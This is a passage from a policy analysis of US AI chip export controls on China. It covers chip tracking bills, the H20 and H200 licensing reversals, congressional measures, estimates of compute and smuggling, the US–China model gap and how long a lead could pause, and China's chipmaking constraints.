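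The bill's sponsors have not presented it as neutral. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says it is "about winning the AI Arms Race". That framing does little harm to an export control, since the chips are supposed to stay out of China. But a safety agreement would need the Chinese government's consent to every device on its territory.

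The United States would control the tracker in the bill. An American company would write the firmware and issue the secret keys, American officials would decide which servers to trust, and the results would go to BIS. CSET recommends that a third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but BIS would certify that party. This could reassure an American company worried about Nvidia holding its data without doing much to reassure Beijing.

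An electricity meter is a better model for verifying an agreement than an export tracker. The household and the power company have opposite interests in the reading, but both can see it, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened the case. A compute meter would likewise have to satisfy both governments. The United States would want proof that China had not altered the meter, and China would want proof that the meter recorded only the agreed information and could not switch off the chip. An export tracker addresses only the American concern.

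Both sides could rely on reply times fairly easily, because the speed of light is the same for each. China could run its own landmark servers and time the replies from chips in Texas, while American servers timed chips in Shanghai. Relying on the secret keys would be harder. If Nvidia issued them all, Chinese officials might fear that Washington could order duplicates and use them to fake chips' locations. They could ask to pick chips at random and take them apart. Alternatively, both sides could build a meter outside the chip, on its power supply or network cables, and inspect every part of the meter. That might avoid revealing Nvidia's designs, but the meter would observe the computation less directly.

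According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to go beyond tracking with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. This system could enforce a limit on training as well as detect violations, since a chip without permission would not run. But if Washington alone issued the licences, it could also shut down Chinese data centres in a trade dispute. The shared digital locks that Sastry and colleagues describe would avoid this, but they would also give Beijing a say over American training runs.

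## Has the national security framing made the controls last?

Neither Biden nor Trump has let China freely buy the most advanced American AI chips since October 2022. But officials have reversed themselves on particular chips several times, twice in return for a share of the proceeds. Whether the controls have lasted depends on which part of the system is meant: the statute and the agency that runs it, the general rules, the performance thresholds, or the decisions on individual chips. Decisions on individual chips are the hardest test of the national security framing, because security competes most directly with a president's other goals there.

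### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the thresholds and sold it in China without a licence for more than a year. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company it needed one. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips that quarter before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders already placed with suppliers.

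The restriction that officials placed on the H20 in April held for about four months. In July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the chip's return to talks with China over rare earths, and in August officials granted licences for it. President Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) quotes an Nvidia executive making an economic argument, that every licensed sale would "benefit the U.S. economy".

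Nvidia earned only about $60 million from the H20 under the August licences, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. A 15% share of that would be $9 million.

Allowing sales of the H200 was a larger concession. Its TPP is more than six times the H20's, and until December 2025 the default was to refuse any application to sell it to China. On 8 December, according to JD Supra, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and a similar chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, in exchange for a 25% fee. BIS put the policy into a rule on 15 January 2026.

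The government collects its share through a tariff. Licensed H200s must enter the United States for inspection before they go to China, and the importer pays 25% when they arrive. The government may have chosen this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

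Officials granted the first H200 licence in February 2026, for small amounts and specific customers, and Nvidia shipped the first chips in the quarter that ended on 26 July. They made up less than 1% of that quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million, so a 25% tariff on them would have raised at most about $220 million. Nvidia says that it has shipped only a fraction of what its licences allow and that the Chinese government restricted the sales. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Its latest forecast assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China (*Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, secwatch.observer, 2026).

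Low sales are therefore weak evidence that the American controls held. Washington had agreed to sell more chips than China took.

Officials kept the language of national security when they relaxed the policy. One of Trump's executive orders requires agencies to identify ten regulations to repeal for each new one they issue. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted the H200 rule from that order, saying "its primary direct benefit is to improve national security". The bureau's head, Kessler, argued in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The tariff on the chip also rests on national security, under section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president tax imports that threaten it. The government gave the same reason for withholding the chip, selling it and taxing it. Such a flexible reason can sustain a licensing system for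 a long time, but it does little to settle which chips can be sold.

The government has also traded controls for diplomatic gains, suspending BIS's rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

Defenders of the administration can answer that it never let China buy the best chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton called its policy "very consistent" in a statement to Newsweek and said that the most advanced chips must go to American developers. The record supports him on that narrow point, since Trump has not opened sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H200's. The gap widened during 2026 because Nvidia began shipping its next generation, Rubin, while BIS left the limits for China unchanged. The policy has lasted if its aim is to keep China a generation or two behind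 in the chips it can legally buy, but any effort to deny China all chips well suited to training advanced models ended in January 2026.

### The scandal behind the November rule

Ten months after easing controls on the H200, the same administration tightened the controls. The change followed a scandal around Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Press reports described a personal relationship between him and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of having connections to Chinese intelligence. Huang stepped down on 12 November 2026 (Business Standard, *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang*, 2026). Four days later BIS issued the remote access rule, which Dille, in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), calls the first policy response to the scandal.

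Investigators have made no public finding against Huang or the company. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by either. According to Stanciuc (2026), *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, Nvidia's board had already unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November and said that information from the government left it confident he posed no security risk.

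Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December matters more for policy than the allegations about him. He said he believed that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and, to its knowledge, had not sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said that their users were not his customers and that identifying them was "a real problem". Nvidia is still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it learned about from recent press reports.

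The scandal probably explains the timing of the rule better than its content. BIS is unlikely to have worked out a limit in aggregate TPP, a list of five countries and a 90-day transition between Thursday and Monday. Officials had known about the gap for years, because BIS guidance since 2009 had left cloud computing outside the export regulations. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes a statement in which the bureau now says it wants to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, which would have been just as good a reason for the rule in 2023.

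So the security framing helped officials justify acting once they wanted to, but it did not make them act. Nvidia also kept its access to the White House despite the scandal. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice during his eleven days out of the job, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.

### Congress tries to write the controls into law

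Many members of Congress do not trust presidents to keep the controls in place, and have tried to write parts of them into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one section has to accept it or veto the whole bill.

The first attempt was the Gain AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana backed in 2025. It would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with support from the White House, and negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill. Trump's H200 rule included a similar preference for American buyers in January 2026, but BIS can remove that condition at any time.

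In July 2026 supporters moved three new measures into the defence bill for fiscal 2027. As Faisal describes them:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it also covers remote access through data centres abroad.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips.
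- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators have softened it. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, where an earlier version would have banned the work outright.

Beijing denounced the US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions, Mills reported in September (2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). ASML also has a lot at stake, since it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

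*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. Leaders of both chambers agreed to include the three measures, but they also needed the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Politico reported that this was the first time he had signalled support for the bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

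As of 5 December 2026, none of the three is law. Negotiators were expected to release the combined text within days. Both chambers must then pass it and the president must sign it. The same committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Passing the AI Overwatch Act would make parts of the policy harder to reverse, though less so than people might expect of a statute. If the Act became law this month, its minimum ban would run until June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends. The power it would give Congress to block other licences may also be weak. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, but a president can veto its resolutions, as Trump did in 2019. Congress would therefore probably need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a licence that the president wanted to grant.

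### Does security win votes that safety would not?

The bills' supporters have little else in common. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, backs all three measures alongside Banks and other conservatives. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, and its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2. When Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, Warren and two other Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure Trump over his dealings with China, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. After the Nvidia scandal, many Republicans joined the push for tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

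The national security framing makes this coalition easier to assemble because its members don't have to agree that AI might escape human control. A Republican who votes for chip controls is being tough on China, and a Democrat can attack the president's deals without seeming hostile to American technology. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China. Both can accept that argument.

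But AI safety has public support. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote shows that both parties will sometimes resist the AI industry without invoking China, but senators had several reasons for it, including child protection and states' rights, so it was not a vote for limits on frontier models.

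The security votes are limited evidence for the dual-purpose argument because they measure support for restricting China. Members who voted for location checks on chips in Malaysia have not said that they would accept the same checks in Texas, and sponsors who describe the bills as a way to win a race would have an obvious reason to refuse. Safety advocates might therefore take over the tracking system and the licensing office without the support of the members who voted to create them.

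The fate of American rules justified by safety also does not clearly show that a national security framing makes controls last. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order even though its reporting requirement relied on a national security law and so had a partial security basis. The AI Diffusion Rule rested entirely on national security, and the Trump administration dropped it four months after publication. Both were recent acts of one administration that the next could abandon on its own. The older chip controls could have been removed the same way, but officials, companies and members of Congress were used to them, and a president who removed them would have looked weak on China.

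Two other safety measures did better. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, created under Biden, became CAISI in June 2025. Its new instructions emphasised national security and competitiveness, but it kept testing models. This is probably the strongest single example in favour of the security framing, because the same office continued under a different justification. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law did not need China as a justification, but it is only a state law, and a federal law could override it.

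### Which layers have lasted?

The parts of the chip controls differ widely in how well they have survived:

| Layer | Record up to December 2026 | Durable? |
|---|---|---|
| The statute, ECRA | In force since 2018 under three administrations, with no expiry date | Yes |
| The agency, BIS | Same powers, with a growing budget | Yes |
| Licence requirement for leading chips going to China | Continuous since October 2022 | Yes |
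| Performance thresholds | Revised in October 2023; a separate, higher limit for case-by-case review added in January 2026 | Partly |
| Presumption of denial for China | Dropped for H200-class chips in January 2026, kept for better ones | Partly |
| Decisions on single chips | H20 restricted and then licensed within about four months; H200 opened by announcement | No |
| Rules for the rest of the world | Diffusion Rule never enforced; remote access rule only weeks old | Not so far |

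All seven layers share the national security framing, so the number of people who have to agree to a change is a better predictor of how long each layer will last. Repealing ECRA would take both chambers of Congress and normally the president. BIS can rewrite a rule without public comment or much risk in court, and can restrict a chip with a letter to one company. This flexibility makes it possible to impose controls quickly for safety, but also to drop them quickly.

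The thresholds fall in between because they can stay the same while their effect changes. A TPP of 4,800 has triggered the licence requirement since 2023, but the January 2026 policy made licences for China realistic for chips with a TPP under 21,000, more than four times as high. This was the most important relaxation since the controls began, and it left the main threshold unchanged.

The lasting parts of the controls are useful for safety. A permanent statute, an experienced agency and a continuous licensing record would all help a government that wanted to know where advanced chips are. A plan that depends on denying China a fixed amount of compute for ten years is much weaker, since one president changed that amount three times between April 2025 and January 2026.

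Presidential discretion over chip sales could also help AI safety, which supporters of stricter laws tend to overlook. A president who can exchange chips for revenue or a trade truce could also exchange them for safety commitments, but only if the law allowed the sale. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China until at least the middle of 2028. Until then, a president who wanted to offer them to Beijing in return for limits on dangerous training runs would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

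## How far have the controls held back Chinese AI, and does the delay help safety?

By late 2026 the United States had about seven times as much AI compute as China, and the best Chinese models were roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones. The controls probably explain much of China's compute shortage, although Chinese developers also have less money to spend. A lead of a few months could give American developers time for extra safety work, but they have used little of it for that.

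### Who has the compute?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 10% of the compute but 18% of the chips, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, since companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay by the technology analyst Dan Wang, also gives a ratio of about seven to one between US and Chinese compute.

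Estimates of China's total compute depend on whether they count the chips its companies own or the chips they use. Epoch AI's figures on chip ownership leave out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include both. It arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed), or an eighth of the world's total. A colleague's independent estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, was nearly the same.

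| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to estimate what China would have without the controls. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington also allowed large sales of a newer Nvidia chip.

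But China might not have bought all the chips on offer. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 policy could allow up to a million chips to be exported. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, partly because Beijing restricted purchases. Money also limits purchases. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

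Chinese lab leaders have complained about limited access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. If other Chinese labs are in the same position, the shortage slows research more than China's total compute would suggest.

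### Three months or seven?

AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in work listed in its *Open-weight models*. Both figures measure how long ago a closed model reached the level that the best open-weight model has now. Nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so they are a fair proxy for the gap between the countries.

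The two counts use different tests. Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into a general index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same index and finds the gap fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months. On another general index, Epoch AI finds an average gap of 4 months since January 2026.

Hacking is a narrower skill and may be harder for developers to copy, because American companies block many hacking requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models released in 2026 performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

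The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident, so a general index built largely on public tests probably understates the gap.

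None of these counts includes the models that American developers use internally before release, so the gap between the best American and Chinese systems may be wider than any of them. But a plan that depends on a lead would be safer if it assumed three months rather than seven.

### How many restricted chips reached China?

Researchers estimate smuggling by starting from known cases and guessing how many more went unnoticed. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) used this method for the Washington think tank CNAS and reached a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year.

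Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the work to the end of 2025 with two calculations. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it by assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes public, most likely about a quarter. This gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, and allowed for buyers who deal directly with smugglers. This gave 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

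Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. Nvidia could not at first find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, but Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Megaspeed is right, Epoch AI's first calculation is too high, but the black-market evidence would not be affected.

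The highest recent figure for restricted Nvidia chips in China comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of these chips had ended up there, not counting chips that Nvidia designed to fit the US rules. The number of chips depends on how much power each model uses. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. If all the chips were B200s at 2 kilowatts each, there would be 750,000, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives an upper figure of 1.5 million chips.

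The 1.5-gigawatt estimate comes from the firm's own tracking model, which outsiders can't check, but part of the supporting evidence is public. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares trade statistics and finds that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures. The servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of a machine with eight leading AI chips. *No Red Flags* counts at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would be about 220,000 chips.

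The category also includes ordinary servers, and licensed H200s could add to the mismatch. Still, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also reports a mismatch in a narrower comparison. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Large-scale smuggling is now hard to doubt, but the highest estimates of its size are still several times the lowest.

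### Why isn't the gap wider?

Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, compute grows sevenfold in about 17 months, so a country with a seventh of the compute might be expected to trail by well over a year. Alexander similarly equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. Chinese developers have trailed by much less than that, and smuggling only partly explains why.

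Chinese companies bought many good chips legally. After the first controls, Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections than the H100 but about the same processing speed. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted the chip in October 2023. They later bought about 1.5 million H20s, which are useful mainly for running finished models.

Rented chips probably contributed more. Before the remote access rule, Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips in South-East Asia. Large training runs there were probably feasible because most of the traffic in a run stays inside the data centre, though ChinaTalk doubts it, citing communication delays over long distances. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's compute.

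Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a Chinese developer gained access to restricted chips lawfully. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of the chips in the models, but a developer could have rented them lawfully abroad. The evidence about Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, is more specific. Chinese financing documents indicate that it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, which Moonshot disputes.

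If the November rule cut off all rented chips, China would lose about a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count, equivalent to about four months of growth in training compute. The real effect will be smaller, because the rule allows licences and exempts smaller customers. But AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the firm had already tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled, and expected Chinese developers to train more at home and run models abroad. Patel and colleagues see this as a drawback, because the United States can monitor rented chips and switch them off almost at once, which it can't do with chips in China. A government that wanted to verify a safety agreement would also no longer be able to monitor some Chinese training.

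Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason for the narrow gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. There appears to be no public estimate of how many months distillation saves. It requires access to American models rather than a large stock of American chips, so the chip controls do little to stop it.

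Better algorithms are another possible cause. Chinese developers have published useful methods for spreading work across chips, and Patel and colleagues list these methods among the benefits to American companies. Alexander argues that Chinese models are no more efficient with compute than American ones, and that most claims to the contrary rest on miscounted chips. Since good methods spread quickly between the two countries, they probably help China keep up without giving it an advantage.

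In *AI*, a commentary on the November restrictions, Parekh (2026) suggests that closing off smuggling, rentals and distillation together would extend the American lead from between three and six months to nine months. No one has yet had time to test this estimate.

### What could a lead buy?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended chip controls on two grounds. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that keeping millions of chips from China could give the United States and its allies a lead that might last, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead. Anthropic has since warned that if China catches up, authoritarian governments will shape the rules for AI.

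Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the safety argument doesn't depend on its motives. A developer that is far ahead can delay a risky model without letting a less careful developer take the lead. But a government can't use the same months of lead both to gain a lasting military advantage and to slow down.

Ordinary safety rules would reduce the American lead very little. Alexander looked at bills that would make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He guessed that such testing might cost $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train. People at AI companies told him that complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs, and he added another 1% for outside audits and chip tracking. The American advantage would then fall from 10 times China's compute to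 about 9.8 times. With compute doubling every six months, that 2% loss is a delay of about five days. Even if his estimate is five times too low, the delay would be less than a month.

Pausing the development of more capable models would cost far more. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and stops, while the follower keeps going. The longest affordable pause is:

pause = (lead − margin to keep) ÷ follower's speed

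A speed of 1 means that the follower covers in one month what the leader covered in one month. At that speed, a follower six months behind would catch up if the leader paused for six months. To stay two months ahead, the leader could pause for up to four months or work at half speed for up to eight.

The answer changes if the follower is copying the leader. If 40% of the follower's progress comes from distilling the leader's models, its speed drops to 0.6 times what it was once the leader has nothing left for it to copy.

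| Lead | Follower's speed | Pause before the follower draws level | Pause that keeps a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 1 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 0.6 | 10 months | 6.7 months |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 4 months | 2.7 months |

The ten-month figure is optimistic because a follower six months behind still has plenty to copy. Unless the leader withdrew its existing models or blocked distillation, the follower might not slow down until it had nearly caught up. Copying makes a lead hard to widen, but a follower that relies on it would also find it harder to move ahead during a pause. Theft of the leader's weights could end the lead in a day. The last row covers a follower that speeds up, perhaps because AI is doing more of its research.

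A compute advantage would help the leader recover from a pause on training, because American companies could keep installing chips during the pause and then restart with more compute than before. This is the best reason for someone who wants a slowdown to value the chip controls, even though the current gap between models is small.

But the calculation treats the United States as a single developer. If Anthropic were six months ahead of Moonshot but only one month ahead of OpenAI, it could pause for only a month before OpenAI caught up. Denying chips to China does not widen the gap between American companies. Amodei proposes restraining competition among companies in democracies through common standards and regulation, but no American law yet limits how fast they may develop more capable models.

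### Has anyone spent the lead on safety?

The clearest examples of US companies delaying a model's release date from 2022 and early 2023, before the chip controls had much time to affect Chinese AI. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of safety work. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 because it did not want to speed up competition, and released it once other companies' public models had narrowed the gap. Neither company had a Chinese rival close behind.

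The delays of 2026 were shorter. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners for about two weeks, and the government took Fable 5 offline for eighteen days. Both measures delayed the use of a finished model but left the developers free to train the next one. No leading American developer appears to have used its lead over China to pause the training of a more capable model, and Washington has not asked one to do so.

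Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5 uses the lead in a more limited way. The gap in hacking ability gives the defenders who received the model a few months before anyone can download one with similar skills. Epoch AI reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. A longer delay would give defenders more time, whether or not anyone slowed AI development. This extra time is probably the most concrete safety benefit of the lead so far, although not all of it can be credited to the chip controls, and the British tests suggest that it is getting shorter.

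Using the lead for a general slowdown in AI development has become a respectable proposal in Washington. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argued that the United States could slow down but would have to secure reciprocal restraint from China. Because the US lead is only three to seven months, it would be hard to pause for much longer than that and stay ahead without such restraint.

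## Have the controls sped up China's own chip industry?

The controls have probably helped Chinese companies sell AI chips while making it harder for them to manufacture enough. US limits on Nvidia's sales to China left Huawei and its Chinese rivals with customers they would otherwise have struggled to win, but limits on chipmaking machines and memory prevent them from filling all the orders. China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls explain only part of the growth since then.

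### What can China make?

Huawei, the telecoms company, designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so it will produce less than 4% as much compute.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
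| Compute of the 2026 chips (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations per second (trillions) | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 (Ascend 950DT) | 8,000 (B300) |

Huawei's disadvantage is probably larger than the gap in these specifications, because its software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

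The Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES (2026) expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That would be about 13% of the world market. The state-run Global Times reports that Huawei has brought forward its next leading chip by nine months, to early 2027 (Ma, 2026).

SMIC, China's most advanced contract manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's new processors. It can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it uses the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), and prints the finest patterns in several passes. Its process is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometre process and fits half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one used to make Nvidia's newest chips.

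Extra passes take time and create more chances for defects, which lower the yield (the share of chips that work), especially for large chips. Epoch AI calculates that a defect density that leaves 70% of small phone processors working would leave only about 12% of the largest AI processors usable. This is probably why Huawei made the two processors inside the Ascend 950 smaller than those in its predecessor.

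Even so, Huawei is shorter of high-bandwidth memory than of SMIC's manufacturing capacity. In an earlier forecast, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced factories to process 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026 and thought that Huawei's Ascend chips would need 20,000 at most. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips made this year will use the Chinese version. Another 750,000 will use slower, more ordinary memory. The remaining 510,000 or so depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

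The figure of 240,000 may be too high. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without saying where it came from. Memory costs have also pushed up the price of Chinese AI chips, by as much as 50% in two months according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

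### Why machines and memory matter more than finished chips

A ban on selling finished chips to China works like a very high tariff. It removes the strongest foreign competitor and gives local companies revenue and a reason to improve. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory hold those companies back by limiting how many chips anyone in China can make, regardless of demand.

The United States and its allies built up these controls in stages. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of American equipment to advanced Chinese chip factories and required Americans to get a licence before supporting them. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their own chipmaking machines in 2023, and BIS extended its rules to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

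Chinese companies used the gaps between these dates to buy foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, they bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before the memory rule took effect. Huawei also obtained about $500 million of advanced wafers from TSMC through a shell company. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Much of Huawei's rapid growth therefore depended on foreign parts that the controls were supposed to keep out.

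Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its 2028 output would be just under a million H100-equivalents, or about 1% of Nvidia's. That projection already assumes CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to this memory by 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025.

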